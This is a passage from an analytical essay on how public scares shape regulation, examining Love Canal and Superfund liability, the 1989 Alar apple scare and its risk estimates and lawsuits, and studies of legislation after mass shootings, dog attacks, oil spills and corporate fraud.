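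Jorling also remembered a site where officials had wrongly assured residents that their water was safe. In Toone, Tennessee, a pesticide company had been dumping bad batches of its product for years. Residents complained that their well water tasted foul and gave them rashes. The county tested the wells and declared them clean, and when the complaints continued, the state did the same. Both had tested only for germs. After Al Gore, then a young congressman, asked the EPA to investigate, its laboratory found very high levels of dangerous chemicals, and the state condemned the wells. Few states could have done better. In Kentucky, the EPA had paid for two machines that could identify such chemicals, but they were still in their crates because nobody there knew how to use them.

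The agency then tried to create the alarm it needed. Jorling said that his team looked for sites that would attract criticism of the EPA, since Congress would not act otherwise. They flew congressional staff to the "Valley of the Drums" in Kentucky, where waste was oozing from half-buried barrels, and made sure that reporters came too. One Republican aide complained on the plane that the EPA was contriving the issue, but he later became one of the law's most active supporters. This is a clear case of availability entrepreneurs inside a government, although the vivid example they promoted was of a real problem that officials had neglected.

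Their proposal still almost failed. Twenty-two of the 24 federal agencies consulted opposed it, and the White House budget office withdrew its support the night before Carter was due to announce it. Carter overruled the budget director a week later. The EPA's *Administration Proposes Hazardous Waste Cleanup Fund* (1979) put the cost at $1.625 billion over four years. Carter's message to Congress, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, said Love Canal clearly demonstrated the consequences of bad waste disposal.

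Eighteen months of hearings and bargaining followed. Senator Alan Simpson, a former trial lawyer, attacked the liability rules as extreme. The chemical industry's trade association fought the bill until the head of DuPont broke with it and supported the bill. Congress passed the law after the 1980 election and provided $1.6 billion over five years. Jorling told the EPA that the law kept the core of what his team had proposed. In polls at the time, 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned dumps. Publicity was probably essential to the law's passage, as Kuran and Sunstein argue, but opponents had plenty of time to make their case.

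### How the liability rules caused delay

Superfund liability is strict, so a company can owe money even if it was careful. It is also retroactive, covering waste that the company dumped legally decades before the law existed. Liability is usually joint and several, which allows the government to collect the whole bill from any one of the responsible companies when nobody can divide the harm among them. The act refers to the liability standard in the Clean Water Act's section on spills, and the courts worked out the remaining liability rules.

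Congress took a rule that worked tolerably well for spills and applied it to old dumps, where it is much harder to establish who is responsible. A tanker spill usually has one obvious culprit and fresh evidence, while an old dump may have had hundreds of customers, some of them now bankrupt and most without records. If cleaning up a dump used by 50 companies costs $40 million, the EPA can demand the full amount from a company that sent 2% of the waste. That company can then sue the other 49, and many of them will argue with their insurers about who should pay.

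Superfund was expensive, and its clean-ups were slow. Acton and Dixon of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992) that about 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims in 1989 went to lawyers and other transaction costs. The share was about 21% for very large industrial companies. The EPA put Love Canal on its National Priorities List in 1983 and did not take it off until 2004.

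Jorling blamed the Reagan administration for this. He and his colleagues had expected the government to clean up first and bill the companies afterwards, so that they would face a known sum and settle quickly. Instead, officials tried to get everyone to agree on a plan before work started. Jorling had an obvious interest in defending his own design, but his point is plausible, because the same liability rule would probably have caused less delay if the fund had been large enough to pay for the work first. Besides litigation, there were delays because engineers needed years to trace polluted groundwater and because Congress added demanding standards in 1986 for how clean a site had to be.

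The liability rules were meant to deter as well as to raise money. Cummings said that deterrence and compensation were the drafters' main aims and that he was proudest of having made companies more careful with dangerous materials. He conceded that the rules had also given some companies a reason to hide their old dumps. But no liability rule can deter dumping that has already happened, so the deterrence argument supports strict liability for new waste much better than it supports retroactive liability for old waste.

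The fund's tax was simpler because nearly all organic chemicals start as oil or natural gas. Jorling's team worked out that the government could raise billions of dollars from only about six collection points. The tax was cheap to collect, but a chemical company paid the same whether it treated its waste or dumped it. The tax lapsed at the end of 1995, and general taxpayers then covered more of the cleanup costs. Congress restored the tax on chemicals from July 2022 and on oil from January 2023.

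The priority list was supposed to direct money to the worst places. The EPA scored sites by hazard and announced its first 114 top-priority sites in October 1981. A high score made a site eligible for federal clean-up money, but it did not show that cleaning the site would do enough good to justify the cost.

### What the clean-ups cost and achieved

By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund. Kuran and Sunstein argue that this money could have saved many more lives elsewhere, since smoking was killing about 400,000 Americans a year and poor diet and lack of exercise another 300,000. This is a fair criticism of the nation's priorities, but without Superfund, Congress might not have spent the same money on diet and exercise, especially because much of it came from a tax designed for waste sites.

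The harshest estimate of the benefits comes from Hamilton and Viscusi (1999), in *How Costly Is "Clean"?* They calculated how many cancers clean-up would prevent at each of 150 sites. At most sites it would prevent less than a tenth of one case, at a cost of over $100 million per case prevented. American regulators at the time typically valued a prevented death at a few million dollars, so many of these clean-ups were very poor value for preventing cancer. But the calculation leaves out effects on births, where the evidence of harm from waste sites is strongest.

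House prices are a broader measure, because buyers who care about the risk for any reason should pay more to live near a clean site. *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?* (Greenstone and Gallagher, 2008) compared the areas around the first 400 sites to qualify for Superfund with the areas around 290 sites that narrowly missed qualifying. Places just above and just below the cut-off should be similar in other ways, which makes this a good comparison. Prices, rents and population near the Superfund sites rose by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. The average clean-up cost $43 million, and the local benefits seemed to be far smaller.

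Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2013), in *Does Cleanup of Hazardous Waste Sites Raise Housing Values?*, used finer data and, unlike Greenstone and Gallagher, found that nearby prices rose by roughly 19% to 24% after the EPA finished with a site and took it off the list. The cheapest houses gained the most. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Greenstone and Gallagher measured prices across whole neighbourhoods after a site qualified, when work at many sites was still unfinished. The cheap houses closest to a dump also have little effect on a neighbourhood's typical price.

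Even by the larger estimate, not every clean-up is worthwhile. If houses near a site are worth $150,000 and gain 20%, each gains $30,000, and it takes more than 1,400 of them to match a cost of $43 million. A clean-up could easily be worthwhile in a crowded neighbourhood but would not be at a remote dump. House prices also reflect fear as well as danger, so a clean-up that restores prices after a scare can benefit owners even if it improves nobody's health.

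Studies of children avoid that problem. In *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (2011), Currie, Greenstone and Moretti compared births within 2 kilometres of a site with births between 2 and 5 kilometres away, before and after the clean-up, in five large states. Living close to a site before its clean-up was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk of birth defects. Greenstone had also helped to write the pessimistic study of house prices, so this result is unlikely to reflect a bias in favour of Superfund. The two studies may differ because buyers don't know about the risk, in which case house prices will understate the benefits of clean-up.

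Newer studies support the same conclusion. *The Developmental Consequences of Superfund Sites* (Persico, Figlio and Roth, 2020) compared siblings in Florida whose mothers lived within two miles of a site. Children conceived before the clean-up were 7.4 percentage points more likely to repeat a school grade than siblings conceived after it. *Superfund Cleanups and Children's Lead Exposure* (Klemick, Mason and Sullivan, 2020) found that cleaning up lead-contaminated sites reduced the risk of high blood lead by 13% to 26% among children within 2 kilometres. These studies make it hard to argue that the danger was imaginary at every site, but they aren't a full cost-benefit analysis and provide little evidence about remote sites with no children nearby.

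### The target, the timing and the rule

Sunstein returned to Love Canal with the economist Richard Zeckhauser in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), which argues that people overreact most to frightening risks that others impose on them, because they are indignant as well as afraid. This argument describes the residents of Love Canal well, but as an account of the law it combines three questions that have different answers.

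The law's target was reasonable but too broad. Old dumps did threaten some people, especially pregnant women and young children living close by, and the authorities in Tennessee had twice told such people their water was clean. But the alarm made every dump look like Love Canal and gave Congress little reason to distinguish a site with a thousand children nearby from one with none. That is probably the cascade's most lasting harm. In 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste first among environmental problems, above air and water pollution that reached far more people.

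It is hard to call the law's timing hasty. States could not identify the chemicals in their own wells, and no federal agency had the money or authority to clean up a dump whose owner had disappeared. If the birth-weight studies are right, the worst harm at Love Canal came decades before the government acted. The rushed decisions were local, above all the order to move 700 families days after the leak of a study that had no control group.

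The liability rule slowed Superfund more than the alarm did, and the alarm did not produce the rule. The drafters chose it because Congress knew it from oil spills and because it kept the cost off the federal budget. A calmer Congress might well have made the same choice five years later. Someone needed to ask how a rule for one ship and one spill would work with 50 companies and a 30-year-old dump, and Congress had more than two years to do so.

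## The Alar scare and the rules that followed

The Alar scare of 1989 is often cited as an example of panic over a trivial risk. Kuran and Sunstein correctly report that an environmental group exaggerated a danger, a television programme spread the claim, and parents stopped buying apples. But they leave out that the EPA had announced plans to ban Alar 25 days before the programme, and they misstate what the most alarming figure meant. No hasty law against Alar followed. Shoppers did most of the damage within weeks by refusing to buy apples, most of which had probably never been sprayed with Alar.

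### The chemical and the mice

Alar was the Uniroyal Chemical Company's trade name for daminozide, a growth regulator. Growers of potted chrysanthemums could use it from 1963 and apple growers from 1968. It kept apples on the tree longer, improved their colour and helped them last in storage. American law classes growth regulators as pesticides, but Alar did not kill pests. Kuran and Sunstein seem to have missed this, since they suppose that its substitutes might work equally well "against pests." Alar entered the flesh of the fruit, so washing or peeling could not remove it.

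The main worry was unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine, or UDMH, which is also a rocket fuel. Alar contained traces of it, and more formed when processors heated apples to make juice or sauce. The EPA estimated, from a study of miniature pigs, that the body converts about 1% of the Alar a person eats into UDMH. Small children had the highest exposure because they eat and drink more apple products for their weight. According to the agency's notice in the Federal Register of May 24, 1989, infants who were not breastfeeding took in nearly nine times as much UDMH per kilogram of body weight as the average American.

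According to the Los Angeles Times' *It’s About Apples, and Growers’ Attempt to Make Them Redder*, feeding tests in the 1970s had linked UDMH to tumours in mice and hamsters, and an Air Force inhalation study found tumours in rats but none in dogs or hamsters. The early feeding tests had flaws, so the EPA made Uniroyal run better ones. After a year, rats drinking water with up to 100 parts per million of UDMH had no more tumours than rats drinking plain water, and mice drinking up to 20 parts per million had no significant increase. But at 80 parts per million, 11 of 53 male mice and 8 of 51 females had blood-vessel tumours, compared with none of the 88 mice that drank plain water. Lung tumours were also more common at that dose.

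Uniroyal had warned that doses above 20 parts per million would endanger the animals' lives. The EPA disagreed and insisted on 40 and 80. The American Council on Science and Health's *An Unhappy Anniversary*, which is highly critical of the scare, reports that 80% of the male mice died early from poisoning, not cancer. If so, the result is a poor guide to the effect of the tiny amounts in apple juice, because tissue damaged by poison may develop tumours that a small dose would never cause. But blood-vessel tumours are rare in this strain of mouse, and the earlier studies had found the same type. It was reasonable to suspect that UDMH could cause cancer in people, but very hard to estimate how often.

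### What the EPA had already decided

The EPA said in 1980 that it would review Alar, but did not begin until July 1984. In September 1985 it drafted a ban. The law required it to consult a panel of outside scientists, who thought the old studies were too poor to support any numerical estimate of the risk. The EPA then shelved the ban, at least halved the amount that growers could spray on apples, lowered the legal residue limit from 30 parts per million to 20, and ordered the new tests. The panel's objections seem enough to explain why the EPA shelved the ban, though *All About Alar*, an account by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group behind the later publicity, says the agency backed down for "seemingly political reasons."

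Companies moved faster, and by 1986 Gerber no longer accepted Alar-treated apples for baby food, Mott's no longer accepted them for juice, and several supermarket chains were refusing them. Maine and Massachusetts banned Alar on apples meant for baby food. The EPA estimated that growers treated 24% of the national apple crop in 1985 and about 10% in 1988.

After seeing the interim results from the mice in January 1989, the agency estimated that a lifetime of eating treated food gave the average American an extra cancer risk of up to 4.9 in 100,000, according to its final notice in the Federal Register (1992). This was 49 times the one-in-a-million risk it usually treated as negligible. On February 1 the agency announced that it would start proceedings to ban Alar on food, but it let growers keep using the chemical for another 18 months.

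The argument on television that month was mostly about how quickly to remove Alar from the market. John Moore, the EPA's acting head, told CBS that Alar should come off the market and that regulators would not have approved it as a new product. But he thought the evidence did not justify an emergency suspension, and the ordinary process could take five years. NRDC had already sued the EPA to force a ban and lost in the lower courts.

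### A publicity plan and a boycott

NRDC's report, *Intolerable Risk*, examined 23 farm chemicals in the diets of children under six. To publicise it, NRDC hired a public relations firm, Fenton Communications, which gave CBS's *60 Minutes* the exclusive right to break the story. Kuran and Sunstein quote the plan, which clearly shows what an availability entrepreneur does. It was to repeat the message in so many places that ordinary shoppers could not avoid it, until the story would "achieve a life of its own."

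About 40 million people watched the broadcast on February 26, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). It opened with a skull and crossbones on a red apple and called Alar the most potent cancer-causing agent in the food supply. Meryl Streep founded the campaign group Mothers and Others for Pesticide Limits. Frightened parents rang doctors and poison-control centres, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Schools took apples off their menus.

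By spring, apple purchases had fallen by as much as 60%, according to some estimates that NRDC mentions. In *Auvil v. CBS 60 MINUTES* (1992), a federal judge in the Eastern District of Washington put the growers' losses at perhaps $75 million. NRDC says growers reported $100 million, and University of Washington Magazine's *Risky business* gives $130 million for Washington State alone. Some growers lost their homes. The Department of Agriculture set aside $15 million to buy surplus apples, and the industry eventually recovered.

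The boycott ruined farmers who had never used Alar. Washington growers said that only about 10% of their state's apples had been treated, but shoppers could not tell which ones and could not rely on the label. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, tested 32 samples of apple juice and found Alar in 23, all from companies that had said they no longer used treated apples. Avoiding every apple was an easy precaution for parents who could buy oranges instead, and millions of them took it.

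Official reassurance didn't help much. On February 1, Moore spoke of an "inescapable and direct correlation" between UDMH and life-threatening tumours in mice. By the end of the month he said that food with legal pesticide residues was safe for people of all ages. Both statements could be true if the risk was small, but they must have sounded contradictory. The government said that growers had treated only 5% of the 1988 crop, whereas Consumers Union found Alar in 55% of the raw apples it tested, according to HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, a defence of NRDC. The two figures measure different things, and the tested apples may not have been typical. Then the apple industry ran advertisements saying that a person would have to eat a boxcar of treated apples every day to be harmed. An industry representative later admitted that this argument was dishonest.

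It is uncertain how much of this was a cascade. Forty million people saw the same frightening programme that evening, so much of the first drop in sales could have come from people who became alarmed independently. The weeks of repeated coverage and the spread of school bans fit a cascade better. Kuran and Sunstein argue that urging restraint became risky once children's lives seemed to be at stake. Some people may well have kept quiet for that reason, but the EPA and the chemical industry publicly defended the food supply as soon as the report came out, and a spokesman for California's agriculture department called the report "irresponsible fear-mongering." Parents could easily hear these doubts, though many may not have believed them.

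The EPA formally proposed its ban in May. In June, Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for use on food and offered to buy back stocks. In November, the agency cancelled the approvals at the company's request, as EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989) announced. Uniroyal still maintained that Alar was safe. Kuran and Sunstein say that desperate apple growers had asked it to withdraw the product and that it wanted to avoid the cost of contesting a ban. The EPA's February plan would have let growers use Alar until the middle of 1990, so the scare probably ended its use in orchards about a year early. The difference may have been greater if Uniroyal would otherwise have fought the ban.

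### How large the risk was

NRDC estimated that 5,500 to 6,200 children might get cancer at some point in their lives because of what they ate before the age of six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preschoolers Face ‘Intolerable Risk’ From Pesticides, Group Says* (1989). NRDC's lawyer also said "over a lifetime" in the broadcast. Kuran and Sunstein wrongly write that NRDC predicted cancer "by age six" in about one of every 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar, which would have meant thousands of small children with cancer within a few years.

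Those totals covered eight pesticides, but Alar accounted for most of the cases. According to HuffPost, NRDC estimated 4,700 to 6,000 cases from Alar and UDMH alone among 22 million preschool children, or between 1 in 4,700 and 1 in 3,700. The figure of 1 in 4,200 therefore fits Alar alone. For children who consumed a lot of apple juice and sauce, NRDC put the risk at 1 in 1,100.

The table applies the three estimates that Kuran and Sunstein quote to the same 22 million children.

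| Estimate | Risk of cancer | Cases among 22 million children |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC, 1989 | 1 in 4,200 | about 5,200 |
| EPA, 1989 | 1 in 111,000 | about 200 |
| EPA, revised | 1 in 250,000 | about 90 |

The EPA's first figure probably also refers to the lifetime risk of cancer from exposure in early childhood. The agency's May 1989 notice implies that each year of eating treated food between the ages of one and six added a risk of about 1.7 in a million. Five years would add 8.5 in a million, or about 1 in 118,000, which is close to the figure in the table.

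NRDC's estimate was thus about 26 times the EPA's. HuffPost makes the gap look much smaller by comparing estimates for different periods of exposure. It calls NRDC's 250 cases per million children and the 45 per million that the EPA announced on February 1 "remarkably similar," but NRDC's figure covers eating treated food for only the first six years of life, while the EPA's covers a lifetime. Kuran and Sunstein, by contrast, quote only the EPA's figures for children and omit its estimate for lifetime exposure, which was about 1 in 20,000.

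NRDC used newer data on what children ate, which showed preschoolers eating 30% more fruit than the EPA's data from the 1970s did. This explains only a little of the gap, and more of it probably came from the tumour studies. Moore complained that NRDC had used data that scientific reviewers had rejected. If he meant the tumour studies from the 1970s, NRDC based a precise and frightening number on evidence that the EPA's panel had thought unfit for any estimate. This is the best criticism of NRDC's report. But the EPA's estimate also depended on debatable choices. It counted only the blood-vessel tumours, because this strain of mouse often develops lung tumours anyway. Using the lung tumours instead would have more than tripled the EPA's estimate.

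All of the EPA's figures were upper limits, extrapolated from tumours in heavily dosed mice down to the doses that people receive. The true number of cases among those 22 million children could have been 200, or 5, or none. California's agriculture department put the risk below 2 in 10 million. A toxicologist at the University of Washington thought that juice from treated apples was about as dangerous as chlorinated tap water. The biochemist Bruce Ames objected that people worry about man-made chemicals while ignoring the natural ones in plants that also cause cancer in laboratory animals, as The Scientist's *Man-Made and Natural Carcinogens* reported. His point is a good reason to keep Alar in perspective, but growers could stop spraying Alar and had no way to remove an apple's natural chemicals.

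Kuran and Sunstein also cite a United Nations panel that found Alar not dangerous to people. In 1989 the panel set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to Caroldi's *Daminozide*. That is about 90 times what the EPA thought the most exposed infants were getting. But the limit was for Alar containing very little UDMH, and the panel set it before the new cancer studies of UDMH were complete. The panel reviewed those studies in 1991.

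The EPA reached the opposite conclusion in 1992, deciding that the risk to the public in 1989 had been unreasonable, even after it cut its risk estimate by more than half. The law required the agency to weigh risks against benefits, and the benefits were modest, since many were cosmetic. The agency expected a ban to increase apple growers' total income by about $1.5 million a year, because a smaller supply of fresh apples would raise prices. Some growers of McIntosh and Stayman apples, who depended on Alar most, could lose over 30% of their revenue per treated acre, though.

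Going by the EPA's estimates, the withdrawal would probably have passed a cost-benefit test if the risk was near the agency's upper limit, though Kuran and Sunstein doubt it would have passed, partly because higher apple prices might lead people to eat less fruit. The EPA expected Americans to buy 160 million fewer pounds of fresh apples a year, or about two apples per person, and put the total cost to society at $18 million to $81 million. If that cost is annual, and if the lifetime risk fell in proportion to the revised figure for children, a ban would have prevented up to about 80 cancers a year among 250 million people. At that upper limit, preventing each case would have cost between $230,000 and $1 million, much less than regulators were usually willing to pay to prevent a death. If the true risk was a tenth of the upper limit, each case would have cost $2 million to $10 million to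 prevent, and the ban would have been hard to justify on cost-benefit grounds.

So a ban was defensible, though not clearly right. Kuran and Sunstein note that in 1998 David Rall, a former director of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and the paediatrician Philip Landrigan argued in *The Washington Post* that the episode rested on "solid science." That fairly describes the decision to remove Alar, because regulators routinely rely on animal tests, but it greatly overstates the support for the figure of 1 in 4,200. Even if the ban was right, the boycott was an expensive way to get it a year sooner.

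### What the courts decided

In November 1990, eleven Washington growers sued CBS, NRDC and Fenton Communications on behalf of about 4,700 others. They alleged product disparagement, which is like defamation but involves harm to sales rather than to a person's reputation. In 1992 the district judge allowed the case against CBS to continue because he accepted that the programme had disparaged every apple in the country, treated with Alar or not. He later dismissed the claims against NRDC and Fenton.

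The growers then failed to show that the programme was false. Their main evidence was that nobody had studied whether Alar caused cancer in people. In *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1995), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that this did not prove the programme false, because scientists and regulators legitimately use animal tests to judge risks to humans. The growers also argued that the programme as a whole gave a false impression, even if no single statement was false. The court refused to consider this argument, partly because broadcasters could never predict what overall message a jury might find.

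The ruling may have been a landmark victory for free speech, as NRDC calls it, but it is weaker evidence about Alar than its defenders suggest. The court found only that the growers had failed to prove any of the programme's statements wrong, not that NRDC's estimate was right. It also did not consider whether a skull and crossbones was a fair way to present a risk of uncertain size, which is a more natural complaint about the programme.

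### Laws to protect producers

The growers had more success in state legislatures. About a dozen states passed food-disparagement laws, mostly in the 1990s, to help producers of perishable food sue people who call it unsafe. Many of these laws treat a claim as false if it lacks reliable scientific support, which is easier to show than that the claim is wrong. Kuran and Sunstein discuss product defamation laws among their safeguards against harmful cascades.

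These laws are probably the most direct legislative result of the scare, and they protect people who sell food. The bankrupt apple grower was also a vivid example, and farm groups had good reason to cite him. The laws may discourage careless accusations, but they could also discourage early warnings about real dangers, which people often have to give before the science is settled. A newspaper that called Alar a cancer risk in 1985, when the EPA's panel found the evidence inadequate, might have had trouble defending itself under such a law.

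Producers still find it hard to win in court. In 2012, the meat company BPI sued ABC News in South Dakota over its coverage of a beef product. Food Safety News (2012) wrote that BPI's lawyers must have had in mind the precedent of the Alar ruling, which required proof of falsity.

### The pesticide law of 1996

NRDC also credits its report with starting the events that led to the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which rewrote the rules for pesticide residues in food. If the scare did produce this law, the process took seven years, compared with 28 months from the first emergency at Love Canal to Superfund.

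The Act resolved an old contradiction between two laws. The pesticide law that governed Alar allowed some risk if the benefits were large enough. But the Delaney clause of 1958 banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, however small the risk, and it covered some pesticide residues in processed food. The American Council on Science and Health (2012) calls the clause an anachronism. It could forbid a trace of a weak carcinogen in apple sauce while the pesticide law permitted more of it on a fresh apple. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, was studying alternatives before the scare. The National Academies' *Estimates of Dietary Oncogenic Risks*, a chapter from that work, calculates the cancer risks of 28 pesticides to compare the effects of different rules. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had to apply the Delaney clause literally,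 with no exception for tiny risks. The ruling threatened many pesticides in common use, which gave farmers and chemical companies a strong reason to want a new law.

The new law took pesticide residues out of the Delaney clause, so a very small cancer risk no longer meant an automatic ban. In return, it made other rules stricter. The EPA had to find a "reasonable certainty" that residues would not harm infants and children, taking into account all the ways they might be exposed to the chemical. It also had to re-examine every existing residue limit. When it lacked reliable data on children, it had to make the limit ten times stricter, so a limit of 10 parts per million would become 1.

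That last rule made poor data on children a reason to restrict a chemical, whereas in 1985 poor data had been a reason to leave Alar on the market. In practice the change was smaller than it looked, at least at first. The Environmental Working Group, which campaigns against pesticides, complained in its report *Overexposed* that the EPA soon adopted a policy that disregarded the tenfold requirement.

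The case for protecting children came mainly from the National Research Council's 1993 report, *Pesticides in the Diets of Infants and Children*. It found that children's bodies absorb and break down chemicals differently from adults', and it supported NRDC's basic complaint that regulators had neglected children. But Congress had asked for the study in 1988, and the EPA was already waiting for the results when NRDC released its own report in February 1989. Landrigan, who later defended the science behind the Alar episode, chaired the Council's committee.

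The scare may still have made the 1993 report harder to ignore. Food companies responded to the report mildly, and an NRDC scientist told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that they could no longer get away with saying that residues were not a problem. But the scare was at most one of several causes, along with the 1992 ruling, the Research Council's work and the industry's wish to escape the Delaney clause.

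Congress had an opportunity to act in a panic in May 1989, when apple sales were still low and a House subcommittee held a hearing on how the EPA set residue limits. *Guidelines Needed for EPA's Tolerance Assessments of Pesticide Residues in Food* (Hembra, 1989) was the General Accounting Office's testimony at that hearing. Congress waited for the science and then passed a compromise without a dissenting vote. Alar is therefore weak evidence that panic produces hasty statutes, but much better evidence that shoppers can punish a whole industry before regulators finish their work. If Congress made a mistake about children and pesticides, it was probably taking three years to act on the 1993 report.

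## What rules written after a shock usually look like

Kuran and Sunstein chose Love Canal and Alar to illustrate their theory, so they cannot show how often a scare leads to a bad law. Few researchers have studied this. Scholars often say that new regulation follows tragedies and scandals, but Carpenter and Sin complained in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that hardly anyone had tested the idea.

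*Policy Shock*, a book about oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan, does not solve this problem. In its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they picked cases where regulation typically did change after a crisis, because they wanted to know how it changes. As exceptions, they name Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings, which may have produced no significant change in regulation, and the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 without a crisis. Case studies like these cannot show how likely a shock is to produce a law, though they can describe the laws that follow one.

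### How a shock opens an agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that advocates often have a solution ready for years before anyone will listen. They get their chance when a "policy window" opens, usually because the national mood shifts, new officials take office or a focusing event occurs. Thomas Birkland, who did much to develop the theory of such events, stressed that the public and officials learn of them at almost the same time, which makes it hard for officials to keep the problem off the agenda. Repeated disasters may add to the pressure to act but also give experts time to refine their ideas, a point that *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014) credits to Birkland and Megan Warnement.

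The chance to legislate after a shock does not last long. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, learns what a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. The agencies that legislators set up while the public is alarmed usually remain after interest fades. This gives advocates of new rules good reason to hurry and opponents good reason to stall.

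A shock can also supply information. In *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, Lupo (2023) argues that people often discover how a complex technology fails only by studying incidents. American road safety policy had concentrated on preventing collisions, but by 1966 about 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads. Regulators came to accept that some collisions were unavoidable and turned to seat belts and other ways of protecting occupants. Studying aviation incidents led the International Civil Aviation Organization to set language standards for pilots and air traffic controllers. An accident gives legislators a new reason to change the rules only if it reveals an unknown fault, though a reminder of a familiar danger may let them make a change that was already justified.

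### Mass shootings and gun laws

Mass shootings attract enormous attention, but legislators learn little new about guns from them. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all 50 American states between 1990 and 2014. It compares states before and after a mass shooting with states that had not just had one. It counts shootings that killed at least four people, at least three of them unrelated to the killer, and excludes gang and drug crime. Nobody can predict where such a shooting will happen, so the shooting probably caused any difference that appears afterwards. The study starts from the shootings rather than the laws, so it includes the many shootings that changed nothing.

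A mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills the following year in the state where it happened, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of American gun deaths. Each death in a mass shooting seemed to affect the number of bills as much as about 125 ordinary gun murders, although that estimate is imprecise. An extra hour of gun stories on the network evening news was associated with 13% more bills. This fits the idea that vivid examples drive legislation, but deadlier shootings also got more coverage, so the study could not separate the effect of the news from the effect of the deaths.

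Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws passed to loosen gun restrictions more than doubled in the year after a mass shooting. After the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School, for example, Florida passed a law allowing teachers to carry guns in schools. The number of laws tightening restrictions did not increase significantly under either party, except after shootings that killed ten or more people, a result based on only 11 observations.

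The remedy therefore depends on more than the event. Legislators seem to use the attention to pass what they already favoured, especially if their supporters are well organised. During this period, gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. The finding about loosening is less secure than the one about bills, because the two people who classified the laws disagreed on about 48% of them, and the researchers could use only 37% of the laws to measure direction. Their method also misses any reaction that spread evenly across the country. Luca and colleagues add that a large response is not necessarily an over-reaction, since a shock may break a deadlock over changes people have long wanted.

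### Dog bites and an oil spill

*Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?* (Lodge and Hood, 2002) compared policies on dangerous dogs in several western European countries. It concluded that, in the right political conditions, a single dog bite could force politicians to respond. But in Britain and Germany, which it examined more closely, it found that institutions still shaped the response, even though the crisis had removed some of the usual obstacles.

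Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act took effect in August 1991, after a run of widely reported attacks. It banned certain types of dog, including the pit bull terrier. Lodge and Hood found that the police enforced it vigorously for a short time and then only patchily (cited in Harding, 2022, *Responses to the issue of status dogs*). In 2008 the Court of Appeal called it "a notoriously ill-conceived statute" (quoted in *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*, 2025). Parliament amended the Act in 1997 and 2014.

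Yet the ban survived, and Faunalytics' *‘Dangerous’ Dogs*, a summary of an article by two British legal scholars, gives several reasons: some of the banned dogs are strong and can be unpredictable, there was no feasible substitute for the ban, and public and media opinion is hard to change. Governments in the United States and Canada have also banned breeds after bites. *Panic Policy Making* (Brisbin and Hunter, 2015) tries to explain these bans by combining research on moral panics, risk and sudden policy changes. The British law is still a good candidate for a hasty mistake, although a court's low opinion of a statute does not show that it failed to prevent bites.

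A much bigger disaster can lead to less reform. In 2010 the blowout at BP's Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and sent nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico (Balleisen and colleagues, introduction to *Policy Shock*). Four years later, Balleisen suggested that the changes in regulation might have been limited or cosmetic. He thinks significant reform is more likely if a government had already worked on proposals that opponents blocked, if there are clear villains and victims, and if the crisis feels close to home. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, adds that people in a safer society may find an accident more scandalous. When a dog bites a child in a local park, the attacker is obvious and the victim could be anyone's child, which may be why legislators sometimes respond more strongly to a dog attack than to an oil spill.

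Balleisen also notes that reform after a crisis often takes a decade or more. Judging the response after a year, as Luca and colleagues did, misses the laws that take longer to pass, which may well be the more careful ones.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Critics of hasty legislation often cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The House held its first committee hearing on Enron in December 2001 and passed a bill in April 2002, but the bill stalled. In a Gallup poll that June, 20% of Americans had much confidence in big business, down from 28% a year earlier. In July, the WorldCom scandal and the approaching elections pushed the Senate to act, and President Bush signed the Act on July 30.

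Romano's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) criticises four of the Act's provisions. The Act required every member of a company's audit committee to be an independent director, barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited, banned most company loans to executives, and made chief executives and finance chiefs certify the accounts. Romano argues that existing research suggested these rules would do investors little good, and that Congress either missed or ignored it. The rule on loans began as a disclosure requirement, and senators turned it into a ban without debate.

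Romano sees the Act as part of an old pattern. She cites the historian Stuart Banner, who found that British and American legislators in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries regulated securities markets only after prices had fallen. His finding does not show that most crashes lead to regulation, let alone bad regulation.

Section 404 caused the most trouble of any provision. It made companies report on their own financial controls and pay auditors to check the report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) expected this to cost an average company about $91,000 (Bainbridge 2011, *Dodd-Frank*), but a 2005 survey put the first-year cost at $7.3 million for the largest companies and $1.5 million for medium-sized ones. Small companies seem to have paid the most relative to their size. In an earlier survey, companies with revenues under $25 million expected to spend about 0.9% of revenue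 on outside help with the controls, compared with 0.06% for those with revenues over $5 billion, although only ten small companies replied.

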